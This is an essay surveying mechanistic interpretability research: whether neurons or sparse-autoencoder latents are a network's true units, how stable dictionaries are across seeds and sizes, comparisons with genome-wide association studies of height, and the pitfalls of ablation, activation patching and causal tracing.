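- After the team switched a neuron off, activations simulated from its description repaired 73 percent of the damage that could be repaired.
- Agents used the descriptions to write texts that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

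The 95 percent is the least impressive of these results because random text is easy to rule out. A judge who knows that a neuron responds to Colorado can rule out a cake recipe, but might not rule out a passage about Utah. The 73 percent is stronger evidence because the simulated activations have to be accurate enough for the rest of the model to use them. The written texts are also a good test because they are outside the data on which the neuron's description was based.

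The paper's claim is more modest than the title of Cammarata's essay suggests. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic, and conclude that a neuron's important firings have a small set of functions. In 2023 researchers mostly asked whether everything that activated a neuron had one thing in common. A neuron could fail that test and still meet the new standard. Changing the test is defensible, because what a unit does in the network matters more than whether its inputs look alike, but neurons are now being judged by a different test from the one they failed.

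### What neurons contribute to the output

Researchers outside Goodfire have also found neurons more useful than their reputation suggested. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, first released in November 2025 by Arora, Wu and colleagues from the research lab Transluce, compares circuits built from neurons with circuits built from SAE latents. A good circuit is sparse, meaning it has few parts, and faithful, meaning those parts account for the model's behavior on the task. Earlier work had found that neurons did worse than latents, but when Arora and colleagues changed two things in the procedure, the neuron circuits became as sparse and faithful as the latent circuits.

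A better procedure closed the gap between neurons and latents without changing the kind of unit, which suggests that the problem was the instrument rather than the unit. This does not make neurons better than latents, but when the two perform equally well, neurons take less work to use because the model already contains them, while finding latents requires training a second network.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, is active for a password-cracking program, John the Ripper, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds "John" to the output. An automated description of what activates the neuron does not mention the name, so a researcher who relied on that description could easily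 have seen two seemingly unrelated topics and called the neuron polysemantic.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron could still contribute different concepts at different times, so this does not mean that 99 percent of neurons have one job. But a neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector, and they found that its output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. They also found that a model usually uses many neurons to recall a fact, so changing one rarely makes it get the fact wrong. These neurons generally represented related concepts.

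In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, the same researchers tested neurons on three tasks. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods, and helped an auditor find hidden behaviors in models that researchers had altered. Neurons can evidently be a useful unit of analysis, though not the best one for every task.

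### How many neurons a model needs

Goodfire's figures on weak activations came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each model, the study measured how many neurons were needed on each token to keep the loss from rising by more than 2.9 percent.

Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent. But the larger Gemma has 36 times as many neurons, so it still needed about 20 times as many. The number needed rose with model size in all four families of *dense* models, which use all their neurons on every token.

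| Family | Sizes, in parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Both sides can therefore cite a true trend. The share of neurons used shows whether activity becomes more concentrated as models grow, but the amount a person has to read depends on the number. At one second per neuron, reading the descriptions of the 286,000 neurons that the largest Gemma uses for a single token would take about 79 hours. If 3 percent of them had no good description, that would be about 8,600 neurons.

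These numbers do not show that the neuron is the wrong unit, because a larger model may do more work on each token, which would raise the count for any unit. An informative test would compare neurons with another unit, such as SAE latents, at the same loss and across the same range of models.

Unlike the dense models, Goodfire's is a *mixture of experts*, in which a router sends each token to a few groups of neurons, called experts. Tigges and colleagues kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, or 7.8 percent, and left intact a shared expert that is active on every token. inneratom-ai calculates that this rule keeps about 18 percent of the model's active neurons when the shared expert is included. If the selection instead treats all the neurons equally, the model needs 12 percent to stay within the same loss. The activity is still fairly sparse, but less sparse than the 7.8 percent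 figure suggests.

The router can also make neurons look more selective than they are. If it sends mostly legal text to one expert, a neuron there will seem to specialize in law even if it would respond to many other things. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective, so much of their apparent selectivity came from the sorting. inneratom-ai has not run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token is being routed, so the result may not hold there.

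Neither problem directly affects Cammarata's estimate that 90 percent of poles have one main job. That estimate comes from a dense model, and a neuron can be rarely active and still have several unrelated jobs. To test the estimate, inneratom-ai plans a separate study in which people or models label neurons.

### What the critics dispute

Most of the prominent objections to Cammarata's essay concern how much follows from it. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch and said it does not make the underlying problems any easier. Potts is not an opponent of the field. He called its pace of technical innovation "incredible" in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), an essay on why outsiders dismiss interpretability. The companion paper, which came out three weeks after *Media Monitor*'s summary, provides measurements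 that answer part of his first objection. The second is harder to answer, because a list of legible neurons does not explain how hundreds of thousands of them combine to produce an answer.

Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, which works on the theory of AI alignment, objected that the essay gave the public an unrealistic picture and that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of the best models. Researchers have no agreed way to measure such a percentage, but Hilton's point does not depend on the exact value. Someone could know what every word in a legal contract means and still misunderstand the contract. Similarly, 90 percent of poles could be legible while researchers understand very little of what a model computes.

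Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture. His priorities may help explain this view. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post, Nanda, Lewis Smith and their colleagues described their team's shift from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks to solving particular safety problems directly. For such a team, a more legible unit is valuable only if it helps with those problems.

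According to *Media Monitor*, Cammarata conceded that some people had taken his claims too far and that it remains unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. Dan Balsam, chief technology officer of Cammarata's company, Goodfire, told The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* that he does not expect any single tool to be enough. He regards MLPs as fairly sparse and tractable already, but expects researchers to need other methods for attention and for the residual stream, the running state that all the blocks add to.

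Another objection concerns the text on which researchers test neurons. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), the forum user testingthewaters argues that interpretability is meant to explain surprising behavior, so descriptions need to work on unusual inputs. The post suggests testing them on gibberish, patterns that a model has to learn within the prompt, rare tokens that make models behave strangely, and prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The same check caused trouble for direction-tuned cells in motor cortex. A neuron description that fails on all these inputs may be accurate for ordinary text but of little use for monitoring a model for misbehavior.

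### An illegible unit or a weak instrument

The low scores of 2023 justified further investigation, but they could not show whether the neurons had no describable function or the tools were too poor to find one.

The two headline figures, 1.7 percent and 90 percent, also don't show whether the tools improved or the neurons became cleaner, because researchers changed the network, the tools and the definition of success between them. The network went from GPT-2 to Qwen3-32B, and the test went from whether an explanation accounted for most of a neuron's activity to whether each pole had one main job. Any of these changes could have produced much of the increase. Researchers could separate them by applying the 2026 method to GPT-2 and the 2023 method to Qwen3-32B, with one definition of success throughout. If GPT-2's neurons turned out to be legible under the new method, the old tools were mostly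 the problem. If they stayed illegible, modern networks probably have cleaner neurons.

Examining the exceptions more closely can also help. Cammarata describes an automated tool that found apparently unrelated functions for the Titanic neuron. In many of these cases the neuron was predicting that the next word would be "boat", which the tool missed because it looked only at earlier text. The "John" neuron is similar. In both cases, the exceptions came from the instrument and disappeared with a better view of the same neuron.

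Evidence also suggests that tools were not the whole problem. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares neurons in AlexNet, an image network from 2012, with principal components, the directions along which a layer's activations vary most. The most important components explained the network more completely than the most important neurons, and in a user study they were also easier to interpret. A weak tool would probably hurt both units. AlexNet is older than the design changes that Cammarata credits with making neurons cleaner, so this result may not hold for current models.

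A stronger tool brings the opposite risk, because an AI agent that can run many experiments may find a plausible description for almost anything. Random directions in the same layer are a suitable control, and Tigges and colleagues included some as baselines in their analysis of what neurons compute. An estimate like Cammarata's is more convincing if the same procedure gives a much lower figure for random directions.

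Researchers can also test the agent on cases where they know the answer. They could add together the activations of two neurons with clear, unrelated functions and give the result to the agent as a single neuron. The agent is too lenient if it reports one main function for many of these mixtures, and too weak if it finds no function for the original neurons. inneratom-ai could add such mixtures to its labeling study with little extra work.

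## Checking whether the list of units settles and what it leaves out

If researchers have the right unit, their lists of units should become more similar as their instruments improve, and the lists should leave less of the system unexplained. A team can check this while its program is running by repeating the analysis with more data, a larger dictionary or a different random starting point, and comparing the new list with the old one.

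A list that keeps growing is a poor warning sign by itself, because real units can take a long time to find. Geneticists learned this after they gave up on candidate genes and began searching the whole genome.

### Height and depression

Family and twin studies attribute about 80 percent of the variation in people's height to genetic differences, a share geneticists call the *heritability* of height. By 2009, GWAS had linked about 40 regions of the genome to height, but together these explained only about 5 percent of the variation. The gap became known as *missing heritability*. One proposed explanation was that most of the causes were rare variants, which the GWAS of the time could not detect. If so, geneticists had been collecting the wrong kind of variant.

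The GIANT consortium, an international group that pools data on body size, kept enlarging its study of height.

| Year | People | Variants or regions found | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 184,000 | 180 | 10% |
| 2014 | 253,000 | 697 | 16% |
| 2018 | 700,000 | 3,290 | 25% |
| 2022 | 5.4 million | 12,111 | 40% |

In the third column, the list grows 67-fold in twelve years with no sign of stopping, but geneticists also had an estimate of how much of the variation in height it would eventually explain. In 2010 Jian Yang and colleagues compared 3,925 unrelated people and asked whether those who shared more common variants were also closer in height. They estimated that common variants together explain about 45 percent of the variation, before anyone could say which variants these were. The share explained by later lists moved toward that total.

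In 2022 Loic Yengo and colleagues found that their 12,111 variants clustered in segments covering about a fifth of the genome. In people of European ancestry, these segments accounted for nearly all of the heritability that common variants could explain. The map of regions was therefore close to complete, and it contained thousands of real causes with tiny effects.

The list worked less well in people of other ancestries, for whom the same variants explained only about 10 to 20 percent of the variation. Many of these variants are markers that people tend to inherit along with the actual cause, and the link between marker and cause differs between populations.

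Rare variants seem to account for much of the remaining heritability. In 2025 Pierrick Wainschtein and colleagues used whole genome sequences to study 34 traits, and recovered on average about 88 percent of the heritability estimated by comparing relatives.

Research on depression is at an earlier stage. A 2013 GWAS with about 9,000 patients found no variants. Later studies found 44 in 2018, 102 in 2019 and 697 in 2025, when the Psychiatric Genomics Consortium compared about 689,000 people who had depression with 4.4 million who did not. Scores based on the 2025 results explained at most 5.8 percent of the variation in risk, far below the 37 percent estimated from twin studies. The list is long, growing and very incomplete, as the height list was in 2010, so its growth is not evidence against using the variant as the unit.

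Even a complete list might explain little. In 2017 Evan Boyle, Yang Li and Jonathan Pritchard estimated that more than 100,000 variants affect height. In their *omnigenic* model, genes are so interconnected that nearly every gene active in the relevant tissue has some effect on the trait. A few *core genes* affect it directly, while *peripheral genes* act through the core genes and account for most of the heritability. If this is right, a full list would consist mostly of variants that affect the trait indirectly, and researchers looking for a mechanism would still have to identify the core genes.

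Naomi Wray and colleagues replied in 2018 that nobody had shown that common diseases have a small, well-defined set of core genes. They thought the older polygenic model, in which many genes each contribute a little, was enough to explain the data. On either model, variants are good units for predicting height, but a list of them does not explain how a body grows.

### Stitching dictionaries together

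SAE dictionaries also grow, because researchers choose how many latents to include. Leask and colleagues compared eight SAEs trained on the same layer of GPT-2, with the number of latents doubling from one to the next, from 768 to 98,304. The extra latents in a larger SAE might represent things the smaller one missed, or they might describe the same things differently.

To find out, the researchers used *SAE stitching*. They added a latent from the larger SAE to the smaller one and measured the reconstruction error again. If the error fell, the latent had supplied missing information, and they called it *novel*. If the error rose, the latent had duplicated information the smaller SAE already covered. They called these *reconstruction latents* and used them to replace their counterparts in the smaller SAE instead of adding them. They could not test every combination, so they treated a latent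 as novel if its cosine similarity to every latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7.

Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 were novel. One responded to the phrase "make sure". The smallest SAE had no similar latent, and its error was about 22 percent higher on text where that latent was active. Adding all the novel latents to the smallest SAE reduced its error by almost 10 percent.

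So far this resembles the growth of the height list, since a small SAE misses things just as a small GWAS does. The error also kept falling, but more and more slowly. The first doubling of the dictionary removed 18 percent of the error and the last removed 6 percent.

The reconstruction latents are harder to reconcile with a list of real units. Some resembled several of the smaller SAE's latents at once, as if the larger SAE had merged what the smaller one kept separate.

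### Blue squares and Einstein

An SAE can lower its sparsity penalty by merging features, as the example of three colors and three shapes showed. If blue and square each have strength 1 and point at right angles, two separate latents add 2 to the penalty, while a single "blue square" latent adds √2, or about 1.41.

A dictionary with six entries can't hold all nine combinations of color and shape, so a small SAE may learn the individual colors and shapes while a larger one learns the combinations instead. If the shapes also come in three sizes, an SAE can use either nine latents with three active at a time or 27 with one active. The list of combinations can therefore grow from nine to 27 although the network represents only three more properties.

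Leask and colleagues looked for composites in a real SAE by training a second SAE on its latents. This *meta-SAE* treats each latent's direction as an activation and rewrites it as a sum of a few *meta-latents*. The original SAE had 49,152 latents and the meta-SAE had 2,304 meta-latents, about four of which were active for each latent. The latent for Einstein split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. Given only the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, picked the right latent from five options 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent by chance.

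This is good evidence that many latents are not atomic. The network may still have something specific to Einstein, because the meta-latents explained only 55 percent of the variance in the directions. "Scientist", "Germany" and "famous person" describe Max Planck equally well, so the rest of the direction may distinguish Einstein from him. The researchers also studied only two language models and no very large SAEs.

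### Latents that miss cases

Sparsity can also damage a latent that stays on the list. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) examined a latent in Gemma-2-2B that seemed to detect words starting with S. It did not activate on "short", although the model can spell that word. A separate latent for "short" activated instead, and its direction included a small component of "starts with S". Switching off this second latent made the model much worse at naming the word's first letter. After the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from it, switching it off no longer had a significant effect.

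They call this *feature absorption*. The word "short" always starts with S, so an SAE can use one fewer active latent by including the first letter in the latent for the word. The researchers reproduced the effect with four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE found all four. When one feature occurred only alongside a second, broader one, the broader feature's latent stopped responding whenever the narrower feature was present. As in the earlier tests on artificial activations, the SAE produced the wrong list even though features were the right unit.

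Because of absorption, a latent for harmful requests can be inactive even when a request is harmful, so someone who uses it to monitor a model can't conclude from its inactivity that a request is harmless.

In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured how often latents miss cases of any kind. They had a language model write passages similar to ones that activated a latent, then checked whether the latent was active on the new passages too. The average latent was active on 92 to 94 percent of the new passages in SAEs with about 65,000 latents, and on 85 to 87 percent in SAEs with a million. Of 1,347 latents with high auto-interpretability scores, 82 were active on half of the new passages or fewer.

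The new passages do not seem to be the problem. People who did not know where each passage came from judged 79 percent of the missed passages indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83 percent of real examples.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, traced some of the misses to another cause, the number of latents kept for each input. They tested whether rare latents in TopK SAEs stayed active when a text was paraphrased. Raising the number kept from 32 to 128 reduced the average sensitivity of rare latents from 0.645 to 0.497, although reconstruction improved. Quadrupling the dictionary size made little difference. A rare latent's activation is often barely high enough for it to be kept, so a small change in wording can make it inactive. A new training objective aimed at this problem raised sensitivity by 8.83 percentage points.

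The two studies disagree about how sensitivity relates to the number of active latents, which Tian and colleagues found rose together. The studies tested different kinds of SAE, and Huang and colleagues concentrated on rare latents. A paraphrase can also remove the exact wording a latent is supposed to detect. But if a change in training can repair some of the misses, those misses are faults of the SAE and are weak evidence about whether features are the right unit.

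### Changing only the seed

An SAE's weights start as random numbers, which depend on a number called the *seed*. The seed has nothing to do with the network under study, so if SAEs recover the network's own units, changing the seed should make little difference. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with different seeds on Pythia-160m, each with 32,768 latents, using the same text in the same order. They paired the latents and counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 for both the encoder weights and the decoder weights. Only 42 percent of the latents were shared. In a larger SAE on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 percent.

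Adding more seeds only slowly reduced the share of latents without a counterpart. With nine SAEs, about 35 percent of the latents in each still had no match in any of the others. Many of these were easy to interpret, so a researcher who trains a single SAE probably misses meaningful latents that would have appeared with another seed.

Leask and colleagues had found 94 percent agreement between SAEs of the same size. Part of the explanation is that they used an older type of SAE with a sparsity penalty, which Paulo and Belrose found more stable than TopK, the type they mostly used. Leask and colleagues' matching rule was also more lenient because it compared only the decoder directions.

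In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 with different seeds to see which latents reappeared. About 52 percent of the latents reappeared in at least 95 percent of the other runs, while about 10 percent reappeared in 5 percent or fewer. The unstable latents mattered much less to reconstruction and to the model's predictions. Removing them did little harm, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones. Automatic descriptions of unstable latents mentioned fragments of words more than three times as often as descriptions of stable ones. With longer training, the share of unstable latents leveled off at about 8 percent.

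The unstable latents were not just noise, because together they covered much the same region of activation space from seed to seed, even though the individual directions changed. A flat circle, like the one GPT-2 uses for days of the week, shows how this can happen. One SAE might cover the circle with three arrows spaced 120 degrees apart, and another with the same three arrows turned 60 degrees. Each arrow's nearest counterpart then has a cosine similarity of 0.5, so none of them match at the 0.7 threshold, although both sets cover the same plane. Here the plane would be a better unit than any single arrow.

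Stability also passed a check that auto-interpretability had failed. Most of the stable latents disappeared when Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, so these latents depend on something the network learned.

Some disagreement between SAEs comes from training on too little data. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small samples with a full SAE trained on 500 million tokens. The small-sample SAEs came close to the full SAE in reconstruction. But on Gemma-2-2B, only 2 percent of their latents closely matched the full SAE's after 5 million tokens, and 29 percent after 50 million. A team that stops training when reconstruction levels off may therefore stop long before its list of units has settled.

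In *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should routinely measure agreement between runs and train SAEs to improve it. They pair the latents of two SAEs, average the similarity of the pairs, and report that TopK SAEs can reach about 0.80 on language models. This average is compatible with the much lower figure of 42 percent. If 70 percent of the pairs had a similarity of 0.95 and the rest 0.45, the average would be 0.80, yet 30 percent of the latents would have no real counterpart.

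In the synthetic tests, TopK recovered the true features much better than the older type, scoring 0.97 versus 0.63. That advantage may not carry over to real networks, because the researchers gave TopK the correct number of features and the correct number active at once, and nobody knows these numbers for a language model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* also recommends reporting stability across seeds alongside reconstruction error, and notes that combining several runs gives more robust results but takes more computation.

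### The part that dictionaries do not explain

Chris Olah's comparison of undiscovered rare features to dark matter implies that if the reconstruction error consists only of features the SAE has not learned yet, larger dictionaries should gradually remove it.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) found in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* that SAE error has a lot of structure. A linear function of the original activation could predict about half of the error vector and more than 90 percent of the variation in its size. Large SAEs also mostly had trouble with the same tokens as small ones.

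They then separated the error into the part that the linear formula could predict and the part it could not. In the middle layers of two Gemma models, with the number of active latents held fixed, the predictable part shrank as the dictionaries grew, but the other part stayed about the same size. This second part also affected the model's predictions in proportion to its size. SAEs trained on it produced less interpretable latents, which suggests that it contains fewer undiscovered features of the usual kind.

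Engels and colleagues do not know exactly what this persistent part is. Choosing the active latents more carefully reduced it only slightly, while using the output of SAEs from earlier layers reduced it more. It could include structure that a sum of a few directions cannot capture. Larger dictionaries alone seem unlikely to remove it, just as larger studies of common variants could not have found the effects of rare ones.

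### The case for atomic features

The strongest evidence that the lists do settle comes from *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026). The paper assumes that every activation is a sum of at most K directions from a fixed list. It proves that if the features occur in enough combinations and strengths, no other exact list can use fewer directions per input, and a shorter list must sometimes use at least twice as many.

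How well composite latents describe the inputs depends on the combinations and strengths in which features occur. In the colored shapes example, every input has one color and one shape at full strength, so nine composites describe every input exactly. If some inputs are strongly blue but only faintly square, a single composite no longer fits every blue square, and separate latents for blue and square become more useful.

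They also prove that, with the right sparsity, a dictionary that is too small should still recover the most common features, and larger ones should keep those and add rarer features. To test this, they trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two models that turn texts into vectors for tasks such as search. About 70 percent of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger SAE. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59 percent of their directions, compared with a median of 1 percent for principal components.

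The theory also predicts that a broad latent that splits as the dictionary grows should reappear in an even larger one. A latent for words beginning with "a" did this, getting worse at detecting those words as the dictionary grew and then recovering. The dip disappeared when the researchers let the smaller SAEs use as many active latents as the largest, so the splitting may have come mainly from enforcing too much sparsity.

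These results seriously challenge the view that SAE latents merely get narrower as dictionaries grow. But they cover only about 2,900 latents (70 percent of 4,096), which is about 2 percent of the 131,072 in the largest dictionary. Most of the others have been through far fewer comparisons with larger dictionaries. The models are also unusual because they summarize a whole text in one vector, while most SAE research studies the layers inside a model that generates text. Repeating the test on untrained versions of the models would show how much of the agreement comes from the texts themselves.

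Common latents also have problems. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) evaluated more than 600 SAEs and ranked latents by their average share of the total activation. They asked a language model to order three passages by how strongly each activated a latent, using only the latent's description. The model ordered them correctly 61.8 percent of the time for the top quarter of latents and 64.1 percent for the rest. The difference is small, but the top quarter was also more redundant.

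In one SAE, a latent for "the" and another for possessives such as "whose" pointed in similar directions and had similar effects on the model's output, but were rarely active together. Zhang and Wang call this *feature sharding*. Anyone who counts such latents as separate features will overestimate how many the network has.

### Comparing SAE dictionaries with lists of variants

The common latents in an SAE behave somewhat like the variants on the height list. Many remain when the dictionary grows, they reappear with different seeds, and they account for most of what the SAE explains. The comparison fits the other latents poorly.

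Two geneticists who run the same GWAS on the same data get the same variants, but two SAEs trained on the same activations can disagree about more than half of their latents. A larger GWAS sample gives a better estimate of a known variant's effect, while a larger SAE can replace a known latent with narrower ones or leave gaps in what that latent detects. Geneticists also had Yang's estimate of how much common variants could explain, but SAE researchers have no comparable estimate of how many features a network contains, so they can't tell how complete a dictionary of any size is.

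SAE dictionaries therefore resemble the height list only in their most common entries. The evidence is strong against treating a whole dictionary as a list of the network's own units, but much weaker against relying on latents that reappear across seeds and sizes. Peng and colleagues' theory could still be right about the rarer latents. If it is, training even larger SAEs with suitable sparsity on the inner layers of language models should make more of those latents reappear across seeds and bring back the broad latents that split.

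## Checking units by intervention: circuits

A latent can reappear in every dictionary and still have no effect on what the network does, so researchers have to change a unit to find out whether it matters. Before they do, they should write down which behavior they expect to change and which behaviors they expect to stay the same, because the unit fails the check if changing it affects every behavior or none.

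Interventions give more direct evidence than any of the earlier checks, but a correct result can still lead to a wrong explanation.

### A microprocessor and three video games

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied the methods of neuroscience to a machine that engineers already understand completely. They used an exact simulation of the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. They studied three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, in place of animal behaviors. They removed the 3,510 transistors one at a time and checked whether each game still started.

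Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped only one or two of the games. By the usual logic of brain lesions, if removing a transistor stops only Donkey Kong, that transistor is specific to Donkey Kong.

Removing certain transistors does stop only one game, but no transistor is dedicated to a single game. Transistors form simple devices such as adders, which many programs use. One transistor might matter only when an addition carries a 1 into a particular column. If Donkey Kong needs that addition to start and the other two games don't, removing the transistor stops only Donkey Kong.

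Calling a transistor a "Donkey Kong transistor" implies that a fourth game would run without it, but Jonas and Kording thought such findings were unlikely to hold for other games. They suggested that the lesions would have been more informative if the processor had repeated a single arithmetic operation, because the behavior would then have matched the job of some part. More precise data could not have helped, since the simulation was already exact. Engineers explain the chip in terms of adders and registers, each made of many transistors, and the lesions did little to reveal them.

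### Ablation and patching

Researchers who look for circuits usually treat a language model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLP blocks. An edge means that one component's output is part of another's input. The simplest intervention is *ablation*, which replaces a component's output with zero or with its average over many inputs. A component may never output zero in normal use, so this unusual value can itself disrupt the model.

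Activation patching avoids this by inserting a value from another real input. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024) explains it with a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Researchers save one component's activation from the first prompt and insert it while the model processes the second. If the model now answers "Paris", the component probably helps recall where landmarks are.

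The direction of the patch matters. Suppose components A and B can each supply the answer, and the model's score for "Paris" is the larger of their two values.

| Run | A | B | Score for "Paris" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Colosseum | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Colosseum, with A from the Eiffel Tower run | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Eiffel Tower, with A from the Colosseum run | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The third row shows that A is sufficient for "Paris", and the fourth shows that A is not necessary. Both are true because B has the same effect. If the score were the smaller of the two values instead, both patched runs would score 0. A researcher who tried only the patch in the third row would conclude that A does nothing, although the model could not answer without it.

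Automated methods repeat such tests across the whole graph. One of the best known, ACDC, goes through the edges and deletes those whose removal makes little difference. In the first version of the example, a method like this would delete whichever of A and B it tested first, and would then have to keep the other. It could therefore return either of two circuits that both work but have nothing in common.

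### A direction that the model does not use

If features are directions, researchers will often want to patch one direction and leave the rest of a component alone. For a direction **v** of length 1, the patch changes the activation **b** from the second prompt to

**b** + (**v**·**a** − **v**·**b**) **v**

where **a** is the activation from the first prompt. Makelov and colleagues showed that this can change the model's answer through a component that normally has no influence on it.

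A hypothetical component's activation consists of two numbers. The first is 1 for the Eiffel Tower and −1 for the Colosseum, but later layers ignore it. The second is 0 for both, though later layers would answer "Paris" if it were ever 1. Copying the whole activation from the Eiffel Tower run into the Colosseum run changes (−1, 0) to (1, 0), and the model still answers "Rome". If researchers instead patch only along the diagonal, **v** = (0.71, 0.71), they add about 1.41 times **v**, which is (1, 1). The activation becomes (0, 1), and the model answers "Paris". The patch has turned a difference in the first number, which the model ignores, into a change in the second that the component never normally produces.

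Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2. They gave the model unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right name is Mary. A search found a direction in one MLP layer that seemed to carry the position of the names. Patching it reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7 percent, but the reduction was only 13.5 percent after the researchers removed the part of the direction that later layers cannot read. Patching the whole layer made the preference 8 percent stronger. When they replaced the layer's weights with random ones, a search could still find a direction, with an even larger effect.

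Another direction, in the residual stream (the model's running state), passed the same tests. Patching it reduced the preference by 140.7 percent, which means the model usually switched to the wrong name. The reduction was still 127.5 percent after removing the unreadable part, and patching the entire stream at that point gave 123.6 percent. Researchers can therefore test for the illusion, and the result is not a general argument against directions or patching. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in places like the residual stream, where information can't bypass the patch, and checking more than the final answer.

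### Locating a fact and editing it

A year earlier, researchers had run into a similar problem when they tried to change what a model knows. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested the seemingly obvious approach of finding where a model stores a fact and then editing the weights there. It used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, could recall.

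To locate a fact, they used causal tracing, which adds noise to the words that name the subject. In one example, the noise cut the probability that the model would place the Space Needle in Seattle from 0.923 to 0.001. The method then restores the original activations at a few layers and measures how much of the lost probability returns. To edit a fact, they changed the weights of one layer so that the model would, for example, place a Madrid university in Sweden.

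Facts that tracing located at a given layer were no easier to edit there. At layer 6, the usual choice for editing, the correlation between tracing results and editing success was slightly negative, at −0.13. The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8 percent.

Part of the reason may be that the average editing score was above 96 percent at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. In those tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5 percent of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

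They concluded that tracing measures where a model carries information, while editing measures where researchers can override it. This weakens the evidence from many earlier studies, which had edited a component to confirm that it was the right one. Makelov and colleagues later offered an explanation for why such edits work. For any patch along a direction in an MLP layer, they could construct a small change to the weights that had the same effect on that prompt, even when the layer doesn't store the fact.

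These results are from 2023 and 2024, on models that are now old, but newer work on SAEs has found a similar gap. Researchers often choose latents whose activity correlates with a behavior, then intervene on them to change that behavior. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives the example of the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the latent that a correlation-based method ranked first barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while removing the one it ranked 23rd raised the probability from 0.349 to 0.403.

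They chose that example afterwards, but the wider results are consistent with it. Among removals that had any effect, predictions from linear probes got the direction of the effect right in 17 to 35 percent of cases, compared with 91 to 97 percent for predictions from gradients, which measure how the output responds to a small change in the activation. The probes' score may be below one half partly because a probe that reads only the last word predicts no change from a latent that is active elsewhere. Researchers can therefore predict the effects of many interventions on latents if they use information about how the rest of the network responds.

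### Many circuits for one behavior

Even if every intervention is sound, several different circuits may pass the same tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network small enough that they could test every possible circuit in it. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could compute this as "either input, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". These are different algorithms with the same output.

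In a network with six hidden neurons, 85 circuits computed the function perfectly on their own. Each had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations as a set of logic gates, which gave more than 45,000 explanations of the network in total. Preferring the simplest circuit still left more than one candidate. The median number of interpretations rose from 38 with two neurons per layer to 910,000 with five.

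Two binary inputs allow only four cases, so the task rules out few explanations. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on up to four functions at once, the number of explanations fell. This result left open whether a language model, which has far more to do, would also have many circuits for one task.

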